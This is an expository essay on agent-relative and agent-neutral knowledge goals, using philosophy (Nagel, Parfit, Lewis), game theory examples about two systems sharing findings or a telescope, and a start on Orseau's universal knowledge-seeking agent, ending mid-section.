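# Agent-relative and agent-neutral knowledge goals, and why agents that all seek knowledge may still conflict

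## Four things that "seeking knowledge" can mean

In ethics and decision theory, a goal is agent-neutral if it can be stated in full without mentioning the agent who holds it, and agent-relative if it can't. The goal that children be healthy is agent-neutral, while the goal that my children be healthy is agent-relative, so two parents who both hold it care about different children. Philosophers developed the distinction to sort moral theories, some of which give everyone the same aim while others give each person their own. It also applies to the pursuit of knowledge, whether by scientists or by machines built for the purpose. Agents that seek knowledge are sometimes on the same side, since one agent's knowing a fact does not stop another from knowing it too. But the phrase "seeks knowledge" covers several goals, and some of them bring the agents that hold them into conflict.

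### One protein, two systems

Suppose that two laboratories each run a computer system, A in one and B in the other, and that both systems have the instruction to find the structure of one particular protein, meaning the three-dimensional shape into which its chain of amino acids folds. Nobody has the structure yet. The two instructions match word for word, and they still leave open at least four goals. (The names for them below are working labels, not established terms.)

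A may have an existence goal, which means it wants somebody to know the structure, no matter who. If B finds the structure, A's goal is met even if A never hears of it. A message from B would make no difference to the goal, because it was met before the message arrived. A and B can both succeed, and if both have this goal, they either both succeed or both fail.

With a possession goal, A wants to have the knowledge itself, no matter how it gets it. An e-mail from B with the coordinates of every atom would satisfy this goal. Both systems can succeed, and the most efficient way is for one of them to do the work and send the result to the other. But if B finds the structure and doesn't share it, only B has succeeded.

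An agent with an own-discovery goal wants to work out the answer itself, like a crossword solver who covers her ears when a friend offers the answer. If A has such a goal about the protein, B's e-mail does not satisfy it and may put it out of reach, since A probably can't find the answer unaided after reading it. Both agents can still succeed, because A's own work counts even if B solved the structure a year ago, as long as A has not seen the solution.

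The priority goal is to be the first to discover something, or to be the one who gets the credit. Only one of A and B can achieve this, so B's e-mail is simply bad news for A, who learns from it that B made the discovery first.

Real agents mix these goals. A biologist may want the disease understood and also want her name on the paper. She may never have had to ask herself how much each matters to her, partly because the four goals usually lead to much the same behavior. Until someone finds the structure, a system with any of these goals will collect data, build models and test them, so watching A work would reveal little about which goal it has. The goals lead to different behavior when one system has found something and must decide whether to share it, or when both systems need the same machine at the same time.

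### The distinction and its history

Thomas Nagel drew the distinction between the two kinds of reason in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), calling them "subjective" and "objective". Michael Ridge traces the history in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*. Nagel supposed that behind every reason for acting there is a general principle of this form: for every person p and every event e, if e has the feature R, then p has some reason to promote e. A reason is subjective if the variable p occurs in the description of R, so that what matters depends on who p is, and objective if it doesn't. Ridge gives the example of a phone call that would cheer up a friend. If the reason for calling is that the call will make someone happy, a call to a stranger would have been as good, and the reason is objective. If the reason is that the call will make *p's friend* happy, the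 description of R contains p, and the reason is subjective.

The same test applies to the goals of the two systems. The existence goal is agent-neutral because its statement, "e will lead to someone's knowing the structure", does not mention p. The possession, own-discovery and priority goals are agent-relative because their statements do mention p, as in "e will lead to p's knowing the structure".

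*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984) introduced the terms now in use, and Nagel adopted them two years later. Parfit calls a moral theory agent-neutral if it gives all agents common aims and agent-relative if it gives different agents different aims. He argued that only agent-relative theories can directly defeat themselves. In one of his examples, a theory may give everyone the aim that there be less deception, or it may give each person the aim that he himself does not deceive. These aims usually lead to the same behaviour, but when a single lie would prevent five lies by other people, only the common aim favours telling it. The aims "that someone finds the structure" and "that I find the structure" differ in the same way.

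Ridge complains that philosophers have drawn the distinction in three mutually incompatible ways. He calls Nagel's and Parfit's approach principle-based. It excludes particularists, who deny that moral thinking depends on general principles. They argue that what counts as a reason in one situation may count for nothing in another. For example, the fact that an action would give a friend pleasure is usually a reason to do it, but not if the friend would be enjoying somebody's misfortune. Philip Pettit's 1987 version therefore defines agent-relativity by how the reason itself is stated, without a general principle. A reason is agent-relative if nobody can state it fully without a pronoun that refers back to the person whose reason it is.

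Pettit's test has a problem if reasons are facts. The fact that Michael Ridge states by saying "a beer now would make me happy" may be the same fact as that a beer at 6:13 p.m. on 17 January 2005 would make Michael Ridge happy. The second wording contains no pronoun and appears to leave nothing out, so the test would count even purely selfish reasons as agent-neutral. Another approach, which Jonathan Dancy found in Nagel, counts reasons as agent-neutral if someone can recognise them as reasons from a detached point of view. But philosophers disagree about whether a detached observer could recognise selfish reasons. Nagel once argued that no such observer could, and later gave the argument up. A definition ought to make egoism agent-relative from the start, but under this one its status depends on the outcome of a long dispute.

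Ridge's own proposal keeps Nagel's test but makes two changes. First, he weakens the general principle by adding an exception ("unless some other feature of the situation explains why not"), which makes it acceptable to particularists. Second, he ignores trivial occurrences of p. Every reason refers to its holder in one trivial way, as Parfit had already noted, because a reason for p has to be a reason for something that p can do. For example, if A and B both have only the existence goal but only A's laboratory owns an electron microscope, only A has a reason to switch it on, because only A can.

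This report applies Ridge's version of the distinction to goals instead of reasons. A goal is agent-relative if its full statement contains a non-trivial reference back to its holder, and agent-neutral otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry warns that a reason can be agent-neutral without being shared, in the sense of giving everyone a reason to help. For example, the fact that an act would be a violent assault is a reason not to do it, and the principle mentions nobody in particular, but it does not follow that anyone has a reason to reduce the number of assaults by others. This is because some reasons may not be reasons to bring about an outcome. Goals, as the term is used here, only rank outcomes, so this problem does not arise for them.

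Ridge also warns that people often confuse agent-neutral principles with universal ones, which hold for everybody. Egoism is universal because it directs each agent to his own welfare, but it is the standard example of an agent-relative view. "Every agent seeks to know" is universal in the same way. It is true of a population in which each member wants knowledge only for itself and would do nothing to help anyone else gain it. We therefore can't tell whether agents have a common interest just from knowing that they all have the same goal in this sense.

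### Why "I" is not short for a name

Agent-relative goals usually refer back to their holder with "I", "me" or "my", which are indexicals. Perry (1997) explains in *Indexicals and Demonstratives* that what an indexical designates shifts with the speaker, the time and the place, so "I" picks out whoever utters it. If the word were only a convenience, and "I want to know the structure", said by A, meant just "A wants A to know the structure", then every agent-relative goal would be a goal about some named individual, and there would be nothing special about it.

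Perry (1979) argues against this in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* with a story about himself. He once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with every lap, and he eventually realised that he was the shopper he was chasing. He stopped and straightened the sack in his cart. He had correctly believed from the beginning that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but it was his new belief, "I am making a mess", that explains why he stopped.

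No other term can replace "I" in explaining why Perry stopped. Had he come to believe that John Perry was making a mess, he would have stopped only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which contains the indexical again. The same problem arises with a description such as "the only bearded philosopher in this shop". In a variation on the story, Perry sees a man with a leaking sack in a mirror, fails to recognise himself, and says truly "he is making a mess". Although his belief is about the right person, he speeds up instead of stopping. The word "now" is similarly hard to replace. A professor may know all day that the department meeting starts at noon, yet sit in his office at noon until he realises that it starts now. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, Perry (2022) still holds that some indexicals are essential, disagreeing with Cappelen and Dever, who are quoted in *Some comments on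 Revisiting the Essential Indexical* as concluding that the entire topic is an illusion.

If such beliefs are not about a named person, we need another account of their content. The usual view at the time was that the content of a belief is a proposition, and David Lewis understood a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. Learning that a certain glue dissolves in acetone means ruling out the worlds where it does not. Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, describes a case that this view cannot handle. Two gods live in one world. One sits on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other sits on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Both know exactly which world they inhabit, so they know every true proposition. Yet neither knows which of the two gods he is, so each lacks some knowledge that no further fact about the world could supply.

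Lewis answers that believing something is ascribing a property to oneself. The god who learns that he lives on the tallest mountain ascribes to himself the property of living there, which his neighbour lacks. Ordinary beliefs about the world also fit this account, since believing that soluble glue exists is ascribing to oneself the property of living in a world that contains it. The account also explains how two people can believe the same thing when only one of them is right. Lewis takes from Perry the case of Heimson, a madman who believes that he is David Hume, just as Hume believed that he was Hume. If what they believed were a proposition, it would be true for both men or for neither, since they belong to the same world. On Lewis's account, each man instead ascribes to himself the property of being Hume, which Hume has and Heimson lacks.

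Desires work the same way, which is how the account applies to knowledge goals. Perry had also invented an amnesiac, Rudolf Lingens, who is lost in a library, and Lewis gives him a double. One amnesiac is on an upper floor at Stanford, where the way out is down, and the other is low in the stacks of Widener Library at Harvard, where the way out is up. Lingens has worked out from books that he is one of the two, but not which. If both men go downstairs, the Stanford amnesiac escapes and the Widener amnesiac does not. The good and bad outcomes occur in the same world, so whether Lingens wants to live in that world depends on which man he is. He wants to live in it, in Lewis's phrase, "as one of its winners".

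### Notation

Representing a wish like Lingens's requires a world together with a marked place in it, a pair that philosophers call a centred world. Lewis found the idea in W. V. Quine, who had used it for a cat that wants to be on a roof and not in a dog's jaws, in a world where a similar cat might suffer the opposite fate. Lewis suggests marking an inhabitant instead of a point in space and time, as Quine had done. He observes that decision theory can then assign probabilities and utilities to centred worlds instead of worlds and otherwise stay the same.

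One can write a goal as a function V(w, i), which scores how well world w meets the goal from the position of individual i. An agent *a* who holds the goal prefers worlds with a higher V(w, *a*). The goal is agent-neutral if the score never depends on whose position one takes, so that V(w, i) = V(w, j) for all individuals i and j in every world w. Otherwise it is agent-relative. Where time matters, as for the professor, one can follow Lewis and let i stand for a person at a moment.

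The table applies this to the protein. To keep it small, A and B are the only individuals, and V is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Each cell gives V(w, A), then V(w, B). If A "stays silent", B never learns the structure.

| Goal | V(w, i) = 1 when | A finds it and tells B | A finds it and stays silent | A finds it, later B does so unaided | Neither finds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | someone in w knows the structure | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
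| Possession | i knows it | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Own-discovery | i worked it out | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Priority | i was the first to work it out | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Everyone knows | every individual in w knows it | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

If A and B both have the possession goal, the code for V is identical in both, but they can still disagree about which of two worlds is better. In a world where only A knows the structure, A's value is 1 and B's is 0. In a world where only B knows it, these values are reversed, so each agent prefers the world in which it has the knowledge. The case parallels that of Heimson and Hume, with a desire in place of a belief.

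Two systems can also rank all worlds alike even though their functions differ. This happens if A keeps its possession goal and B, like a devoted tutor, has the goal that *A* should know the structure. B's function contains A's name where A's function contains the variable i, which makes B's function agent-neutral, since its value is the same from every position. Having "the same goal" can therefore mean having the same function or the same ranking, and whether the systems' interests conflict depends on the ranking.

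Agent-neutral goals guarantee a common ranking of outcomes, but agents can reach one without them. If A and B wrote everything they learned into one shared memory, neither could know something the other did not, so their possession goals would give them nothing to disagree about. Those goals would still be agent-relative, and the agreement would last only as long as the shared memory did.

The bottom row of the table holds a fifth goal, the wish that everyone should know. It is easy to confuse with the possession goal because the same sentence can express either. "They all want to know" may mean that each wants to know for itself, or that each wants all of them to know. When every agent achieves its possession goal, everyone knows, so the two goals have the same best outcome. They differ in the column where A stays silent. If A has only a possession goal, it has what it wanted and has no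 reason to write to B, but if A wants everyone to know, its goal is unmet until B knows too.

In the same column, the existence goal scores 1 for both systems. A has no more reason to publish than before, and B has no reason to object to A's secrecy. An agent-neutral goal is therefore compatible with complete secrecy, so having one does not guarantee that agents will share what they find.

### What can run out

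Even agents with agent-relative goals have nothing to fight over if there is enough for all of them. Economists call a good rival if one party's use leaves less of it for others, as with bread. Facts are not rival, because B can learn the structure from A without A losing that knowledge.

Information often costs very little to transmit. The economist Kenneth Arrow points out in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that if the cost were zero, it would be best to give the information to everybody for free. But then nobody would have an incentive to pay for the research. In a market economy, those who do pay try to recover the cost through patents or secrecy, and to the extent that they succeed, other people use the information less than they should. They rarely succeed completely, because any buyer can reproduce the information at little or no cost, and using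 it productively tends to reveal it. Information is also difficult to sell because buyers can't judge its value until they have it, and by then they have acquired it without paying.

Arrow's argument implies that a fact does not run out, but it can be scarce for some people because somebody keeps it from them. In the protein case, in the world where only A knows the structure, the structure is scarce because A did not or could not send a message, not because of anything about the structure itself. A single message would end that scarcity, and A would lose almost none of its own knowledge by sending it.

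Unlike knowledge, the means of finding things out cannot be shared by sending a message. They are rival, meaning that one agent's use leaves less for others. An hour of computing spent on A's model is unavailable for B's. A night on the electron microscope serves only one laboratory's samples, and the hours of the person who prepares them are rival too. Credit for being first is also rival, by definition.

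How much this matters depends on the goal. If A and B both have possession goals, A can let B have the microscope without loss, provided B is at least as likely to get a result and will share it. A promise to share the fact then also settles the conflict over the microscope. If they have own-discovery goals, such a promise doesn't help, because each system needs the microscope to do the work itself. A second microscope would end that dispute. If they have priority goals, a second microscope only lets both work faster, because only one can be first.

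## Two agents sharing one telescope: when a common aim rules out conflict

Suppose A and B are now astronomers who share one telescope. It is free for one night, and only one of them can use it. Both want to know whether a certain star has a planet. A would have a 0.8 probability of finding out if A used the telescope, and B would have a 0.5 probability if B used it. Both know these probabilities.

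If both agents have existence goals, each wants only for somebody to know, and they have no conflict over the telescope. Somebody will know with probability 0.8 if A observes and 0.5 if B does, so B wants A to have the telescope as much as A does.

Now suppose that A and B have possession goals and can't send each other messages. B has a 0.5 chance of knowing if it observes and no chance if A does, because it will never learn what A found. So B wants the telescope even though A is the better observer, and A wants it too.

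Reports can end this conflict if they are good enough. A report may leave out the raw data or arrive late, so let t be the fraction of the finding's value that the reader gets from it. B can expect 0.8t if A observes and 0.5 if B does, so B should let A observe only when 0.8t exceeds 0.5, or t exceeds 0.625. A should always prefer to observe, since B's report would be worth at most 0.5 to it. When t is above 0.625, both agents therefore agree that A should use the telescope, although their goals are still agent-relative.

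The threshold is B's chance divided by A's. If B's chance were 0.1, a report that carried a little over an eighth of the value would be enough for B to give way. If it were 0.76, the report would have to carry more than 95 per cent. The conflict is hardest to settle when A and B are equally good observers, because both would want the telescope unless reports were perfect. The fraction t can also include the probability that a report comes at all. If A's reports carry 90 per cent of the value but A sends them only some of the time, B should give way only if it expects a report with probability above 0.69.

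With an own-discovery goal, no value of t helps. B has to work out the answer itself, so its chance of success is 0.5 if it observes and zero if A does, however good A's report would be. The same is true of a priority goal, but the two goals have different effects if a second night becomes free. Agents with own-discovery goals can take turns without reading each other's reports, and each has its full chance of success whoever goes first. Agents with priority goals will disagree about the order. B's chance of being first to find the answer is 0.5 if it observes first, but only 0.1 if A does, because A must then fail and B succeed. A's own chance drops from 0.8 to 0.4 if it has to wait.

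If an agent has both kinds of goal, whether it gives way depends on how it weights them. Suppose B gives weight w to the finding being made by anyone and weight 1 − w to making it itself. Observing is then worth 0.5 to B and giving way is worth 0.8w, so B gives way when w exceeds 0.625.

### A game about sharing

So far, reports have taken no time to write. Now suppose that A and B have each made a finding that the other lacks. Writing a usable report takes time from other work, which lowers the writer's score by 1, but it raises the reader's score by 3. A and B choose at the same time whether to write one, and they cannot make binding promises. Each cell lists A's score, then B's, then the sum.

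| | B shares | B keeps |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | 2, 2 (sum 4) | −1, 3 (sum 2) |
| A keeps | 3, −1 (sum 2) | 0, 0 (sum 0) |

If each agent cares only about its own score, each scores 1 more by keeping its finding, whatever the other does. So both keep their findings, and both score 0 when they could have scored 2. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each suspect shortens his own sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both serve longer if both confess than if both stay silent.

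If both agents care about the sum, the dilemma disappears. Sharing raises the sum by 2 whatever the other agent does, so each would share even if it knew the other would not.

The agent-neutral aim that favours sharing here is to increase the sum of what each agent knows. An existence goal gives no reason to share a finding that somebody already has, so two agents with that goal would agree that neither should spend 1 on a report.

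Agents with own-discovery goals gain nothing by exchanging findings. Parfit gives an example with the same structure, in which two people have itching backs. Scratching each other's backs works better if each just wants the itch to stop, but worse if each wants to scratch his own back. Agents with own-discovery goals may still face a dilemma over their instruments. Parfit describes two parents who can each either enable themselves to give their own child something or enable the other parent to give the other child something better. Similarly, A and B might each be able to improve their own telescope a little or the other's a lot. If each improves its own, both make fewer discoveries than if each had improved the other's.

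### Parfit's argument

Parfit gives a general account of what goes wrong in the sharing game. A theory about what to do gives each person certain aims, and a person successfully follows it when he does the possible act that best achieves them. A theory is *directly collectively self-defeating* if it is certain that, when all members of a group successfully follow it, the aims it gives each of them are worse achieved than if none had followed it. The self-defeat is direct because successfully following the theory causes it. A theory that people keep misapplying, or that makes them unpleasant to be around, may defeat its aims only indirectly.

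Possession goals fit the definition because, in the sharing game, A and B each score 0 if both successfully pursue them and 2 if neither does. Parfit says the simplest cases of this kind arise when the theory gives different agents different aims, what one agent does affects how well the other's aims are achieved, and neither's choice influences the other's. He thinks the last condition seldom holds between two people, because either may later reciprocate. A and B might well share if they expected to trade findings for years.

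For theories that give everyone common aims, Parfit adds a second way of being self-defeating, in which the aims can be best achieved only if somebody does not successfully follow the theory. He then proves that this cannot happen. Suppose A and B have a common aim, and their acts together produce the best outcome they could produce, judged by that aim. Neither could have improved on it by acting differently, so each did the act that best achieved the aim, which is what successfully following the theory means. This step fails in the sharing game with possession goals, because if both share, A could still have raised its own score from 2 to 3 by keeping its finding.

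The proof shows that agents with a common aim can always reach the best outcome while following that aim, but following it can also lead them to a worse one. Parfit gives an example in which two people each choose between three acts. The best outcome is for one to do the second act and the other the third, the next best is for both to do the second, and the third best is for both to do the first. All other combinations are bad. If both do the first act, neither could have improved the outcome alone, so both have followed the theory. If both do the second, either could have improved the outcome by switching to the third, so neither has followed it. The outcome is therefore worse when both follow the theory this way than when neither follows it. Parfit responds that the theory is indeterminate in such a case rather than self-defeating, because it fails to direct people towards the best outcome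 but does not direct them away from it.

Parfit also denies that self-defeat always refutes a theory. The theory that each person should pursue his own interests is about individual rationality, and each individual who follows it does the best he can for himself. But it could not be a code for everyone. If people had to choose a code of conduct for schools to teach, Parfit says, it would be in their own interests to vote against teaching self-interest. Someone who had to set goals for both A and B, and wanted each to know a lot, would have the same reason not to give them possession goals.

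### Can agents with different aims avoid the trap?

Parfit thinks that a morality, unlike a theory of self-interest, has to work when everyone follows it. Ordinary morality tells parents to put their own children first, but parents can face prisoner's dilemmas on their children's behalf, so he proposes to amend it. Where it is self-defeating, everyone should ideally do what makes the aims of each better achieved. If some people won't, each person should still do so provided he expects enough people to join in for the contributors to do better than if nobody had contributed.

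Suppose ten laboratories can each send a report to a common archive. The sender loses 1 unit, and each of the other nine gains 0.3. With four contributors, each gets 0.9 from the other three and so loses 0.1 overall. With five, each gets 1.2 and gains 0.2 overall, so k is 5. A contributor would still gain 1 by dropping out, however many others contributed, so self-interest alone doesn't make the rule unnecessary. A binding agreement would make it unnecessary because, as Parfit points out, if people can promise to contribute on condition that everyone else promises too, making that promise is the best thing each can do for his own aims.

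Hammerton (2020), in *Agent-Relative Consequentialism and Collective Self-Defeat*, applies this amendment to theories on which each agent should bring about the best outcome, but which outcome is best varies from agent to agent. A possession goal has the same structure. He is replying to Andrew Forcehimes and Luke Semrau, who reject such theories because they sometimes imply that everyone should prefer a world in which everyone disobeys them. In their example, Charlie and Debbie will each kill three children unless treated. Each has one dose of a drug, which prevents one killing if they take it and two if they give it to the other. If each aims to kill as few people as possible, each takes their own dose and kills two, whereas each would have killed only one if they had treated each other.

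Hammerton argues that this is Parfit's problem in different words, so Parfit's solution should work for it too. But a theory whose only rule is to bring about the best outcome cannot add a second rule, so he changes the ranking of outcomes instead. He puts the outcome in which everyone cooperates at the top of every agent's ranking. If only some cooperate, it is better for an agent to be one of at least k cooperators than not to be.

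In the sharing game, this means that mutual sharing must be worth more than 3 to each agent, say 4. A then does best to share if B shares (4 against 3) and to keep its finding if B keeps its own (0 against −1). The amendment turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem, although each agent still has its own ranking. So agent-relative goals don't have to be self-defeating. But if each agent expects the other to keep its finding, both will keep theirs, and neither could improve its score by sharing alone.

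Hammerton defends the ranking against the possible objection that he tailored it to the cases that cause trouble. He replies that theories of this kind already contain many special principles, and that this one has a deeper rationale in Parfit's view that people must consider the effects of what they do together as well as the effects of each single act, though he acknowledges that Frank Jackson disputes that view. He adds that, according to several of Parfit's critics, ordinary morality already contains assumptions that prevent self-defeat, in which case it needs no amendment. A bare possession goal, such as one that counts only what A knows, contains no such assumptions, so somebody would have to add the preference for mutual cooperation.

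### Can agents with a common aim fall into it?

The philosopher Mark Budolfson disputes the other half of Parfit's claim, that agent-neutral theories can never be directly collectively self-defeating. In a paper in Campbell and Torpman's *Studies in the Ethics of Coordination and Climate Change* (2024), he imagines 1,000 people in isolation booths, each with two buttons, here called safe and risky. If everyone presses the safe button, each person receives 99 units of good. If everyone presses the risky one, each receives 100. If they don't all press the same button, those who pressed the safe one receive 10 and those who pressed the risky one lose 100,000. Budolfson thinks everyone can predict that the others will press the safe button, so each person ought to press it too. If they all do what morality requires, the outcome is then certainly worse than if they had all pressed the risky button.

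This does not contradict Parfit's proof, because people who all pressed the risky button would also have followed the theory in his sense. Budolfson therefore gives a variant in which everyone gets 101 if exactly one person presses the safe button. In this variant, if everyone presses the risky button, nobody has followed the theory, since each could have improved the outcome by switching. They still all do better than if everyone had pressed the safe button. Parfit's example with three acts already had this feature, which he called indeterminacy.

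Budolfson rejects that answer. He points out that Parfit offered his definition only as a list of sufficient conditions for self-defeat, so a theory that never meets them could still be self-defeating. He also objects that, in Parfit's sense, whether I have followed a theory depends on what everyone else does, so the theory can't guide anyone until they have all chosen. A useful theory has to guide people beforehand, based on what they have reason to expect. On Budolfson's own definition, a theory is self-defeating if each person can be certain that its aims will be worse achieved if everyone follows its directions for choosing than if nobody does.

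His logical point is correct, but the booths are a weaker example than they look. In the original version, a person who cares only about his own units should press the risky button only if he is more than 99.9 per cent sure that all 999 others will press it. Someone with an agent-neutral aim must also consider that if the others all press the risky button and he presses the safe one, he makes each of them worse off by 100,100 units. For him the risky button is the better choice once the chance that all the others will press it reaches about 0.2 per cent. This is still demanding with so many strangers, because if they choose independently, each must be more than 99.3 per cent likely to press it. But it isn't obvious that people who knew they had a common aim would expect one another to press the safe button.

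Suppose they do, and we call the result self-defeat. It still differs from the prisoner's dilemma in how it could be fixed. In the original booths, announcing over a loudspeaker that everyone should press the risky button would be enough, provided they all expected each other to follow the announcement, because nobody would then want to do anything else. Announcing "everyone share" would not help two agents with possession goals in the sharing game, since each would still gain by keeping its finding.

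### Choosing the same asteroid

Agents with a common aim can fail to coordinate even in a very simple problem if they cannot communicate. Suppose that A and B both have existence goals but no way to communicate, and each has a telescope on a different continent. They can measure the distance to an asteroid only if both observe it at the same moment, so they learn nothing if they observe different asteroids. The distance to asteroid X would be worth 10 and the distance to asteroid Y would be worth 6.

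Game theorists call this a Hi-Lo game. Krister Bykvist and Karsten Klint Jensen, whose paper is in the same collection, discuss a version with these numbers from Donald Regan's book *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980). It seems obvious that A and B should both observe X, but this doesn't follow from their common aim. Given that aim, A should observe X if B will, and Y if B will observe Y. If A is unsure, it should observe X if it thinks the probability that B will do so is above 0.375. So A has to predict B, while B is trying to predict A. If both observe Y, neither could have done better by changing its choice alone. Bykvist and Jensen conclude more generally that if a theory only requires each agent to do the best it can given what the others do, it can't guarantee that the agents do the best they can together.

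The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden proposed that people solve such problems by *team reasoning*. A team reasoner asks what *we* should do, rather than what she should do given what the other person will do. She finds the best combination of acts and does her part in it. If A and B both reason like this, both observe X. Bykvist and Jensen report that Sugden proposes that people be willing to cooperate with others who are also willing, while Bacharach holds that a person can't simply choose to reason as "we". Parfit makes a more modest addition to consequentialism, the view that each person should do what makes the outcome best. He says that someone who belongs to a group that could have done better together ought to have persuaded the group to do so, if he could. This doesn't help A and B, who can't persuade each other.

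Always doing one's part in the best plan, whatever the others do, would be a bad rule. If B is going to observe Y and A sticks to the plan, they lose the 6 they could have had, and in other cases a mismatch might be catastrophic. Regan therefore proposed that each agent should be willing to cooperate, find out who else is willing and how the rest will behave, work out the best plan for the willing agents, and then do its part. Bykvist and Jensen object that this changes the problem, because agents who can respond to each other's willingness no longer choose independently. If A and B are cut off from each other and both are about to observe Y, the best A can do is still 6, unless its becoming willing to cooperate influences B. And if finding out who is willing takes effort, that effort may outweigh the 4 they stand to gain.

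Agents with a common aim can fail to achieve it even when each knows what the other will do. *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory* (Fullhart, 2023) discusses two surgeons, Slice and Patch, who can save a patient only by operating together. Each has a child at home with flu, and each knows that the other will stay with his child regardless. It would be cruel for one surgeon to turn up alone and raise the patient's hopes, so each does the right thing, given the other's choice, by staying at home, and the patient dies. Fullhart calls a theory "possibly directly self-defeating" if people can all follow it and still achieve its aims less well than they could have. This notion is wider than Parfit's, and a theory with a single common aim can meet it. Fullhart does not regard this as a reason to reject a theory, which may still be consistent, guide action and give us a standard for criticism,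 as the surgeons' theory does by ranking the operation above what they did.

Adding up scores can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into a Hi-Lo game. In one of Bykvist and Jensen's examples, two agents score 4 each if both cooperate and 3 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, it scores 0 and the other scores 5. The sums are therefore 8, 6 and 5. In the sharing game above, an agent that shares raises the sum even if the other keeps its finding, but here a lone cooperator lowers it from 6 to 5. An agent that cares about the sum should therefore cooperate only if it thinks the probability that the other will cooperate is above 0.25. Sharing findings can work like this when one laboratory's data are of little use without the other's.

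### Agreeing on the aim and still disagreeing

Suppose A and B again share one telescope and have existence goals, but B believes that a software fault reduces A's chance of success to 0.4. Each wants the telescope to go to whichever agent is more likely to make the finding, and B now thinks it is that agent. Their common aim makes this easier to discuss. B gains nothing by exaggerating its ability, because giving the telescope to the worse observer would make the finding less likely. With possession goals and poor reports, B would have reason to exaggerate, and A would have to allow for exaggeration in B's claims. Even with a common aim, an agent may be tempted to lie if it is convinced that the other will misjudge the evidence.

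If the two agents start from the same assumptions and pool all their evidence, they will arrive at the same probabilities. They may still disagree if they start from different assumptions about how often such software fails. But both would rather have the less promising observer use the telescope than leave it idle, so both have reason to accept a coin toss if they can't agree.

More evidence won't settle a conflict that arises because the two agents disagree about which questions matter. Suppose A values a finding about asteroids at 3 and one about comets at 1, and B reverses these values. Both goals are agent-neutral. Each agent has its own telescope for the night. With its telescope, A can make either one finding about asteroids or two about comets, while B can make either one about comets or two about asteroids.

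If each studies its favourite subject, they make one finding of each kind, which is worth 4 to each agent. If each studies the other's favourite, they make two of each kind, worth 8 to each. But whatever B does, A does better by studying asteroids, because one finding worth 3 is better than two worth 1 each. The same is true of B and comets. This is a prisoner's dilemma, even though neither agent wants anything for itself. Parfit's proof doesn't apply because it requires the agents to have the same agent-neutral aim, and "seek knowledge" doesn't give them one unless it specifies how much each question counts. The weights don't have to match exactly to avoid the conflict. If each agent valued its favourite subject less than twice as much as the other subject, each would choose to study the other agent's favourite.

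Agents may also share an aim without being sure that they do. Suppose that A and B both want both of them to know whether the star has a planet. A would certainly share what it found, but B thinks that A may secretly have a possession goal and puts the probability that A will share at s. B knows that it will share its own findings, so it calculates that both will know with probability 0.8s if A observes and 0.5 if B does. B therefore insists on observing unless s exceeds 0.625. Bykvist and Jensen note a similar gap in Regan's problem, where the numbers represent how good each outcome is but not what the agents actually prefer.

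A can't remove B's doubt by declaring its aim, because an agent with a possession goal would declare the same thing to get the telescope. A better solution is for the telescope to send its data to both laboratories automatically, so that B doesn't need to know what A wants. This doubt isn't a problem in the sharing game, where an agent that cares about the sum shares even with a partner that cares only about itself, because the reader gains more from the report than the writer loses by writing it.

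Finally, an agent may have another aim besides the common one. Dietz (2021), in *Collective Reasons and Agent-Relativity*, imagines that you and I are about to save two strangers when I learn that my own child is in danger somewhere else. I can't do both, and you can't save the strangers without me. Dietz argues that we as a group ought to save the strangers, and that I ought to leave and save my child. The conflict seems to remain even if my reason to save my child is also a reason for the group. Suppose the two people in danger are your children. The group's reasons, which now include both yours and mine, favour saving your two children, yet it still seems that I should go to my one. B is in a similar position at the telescope if it wants somebody to find the planet but gives more than 0.375 of its weight to being the one that finds it. Its common aim with A favours giving A the night,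 but B still wants the night for itself.

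## Orseau's universal knowledge-seeking agent

The astronomers in the last section each wanted to know one thing, such as whether a star has a planet. The computer scientist Laurent Orseau has defined an agent whose only goal is to learn about its whole environment. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, places it "halfway between Solomonoff Induction and AIXI". Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that weighs every explanation of the data that a computer program could express. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter devised, uses this method to choose the actions it expects to bring the most reward. Somebody has to decide what earns a reward, and in the 2014 journal version, *Universal knowledge-seeking agents*, Orseau objects that an agent that relies on such a "teacher" is not fully autonomous. His own agent predicts as AIXI does but has no outside reward.

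Nobody could build the ideal agent, because it considers infinitely many possible environments. But its goal is a formula, so we can check exactly whose knowledge it counts.

### Possible environments and their weights

At each step, the agent takes an action and then receives a percept e, such as a camera image, from its environment. The history is the list of all actions and percepts so far. An environment, written ν (the Greek letter nu), is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible percept, based on the history and the latest action. Everything outside the agent, including other agents, is part of its environment.

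The agent doesn't know which environment it is in. It starts with a class of possible environments, which in the universal version contains every environment whose probabilities a program could compute. It gives each environment ν a prior weight p(ν), which is how probable it considers ν before it has seen anything. The usual weight is 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes ν. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simpler environments start with more weight.

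To predict the next percept, the agent averages the predictions of all these environments according to their weights:

ξ(e) = Σ_ν p(ν) · ν(e)

The average ξ (xi) is called the mixture. The formulas omit the history and the action for brevity, though every term depends on both. After receiving e, the agent applies Bayes's rule, multiplying each environment's weight by ν(e)/ξ(e). An environment gains weight if it made e more probable than the average did, and its weight drops to zero if it ruled e out.

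All of this also applies to AIXI, the reward-seeking agent. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) point out in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that, in their programming, the knowledge-seeking agents differ from AIXI only in the utility function they maximise.

### Seeking entropy and seeking information

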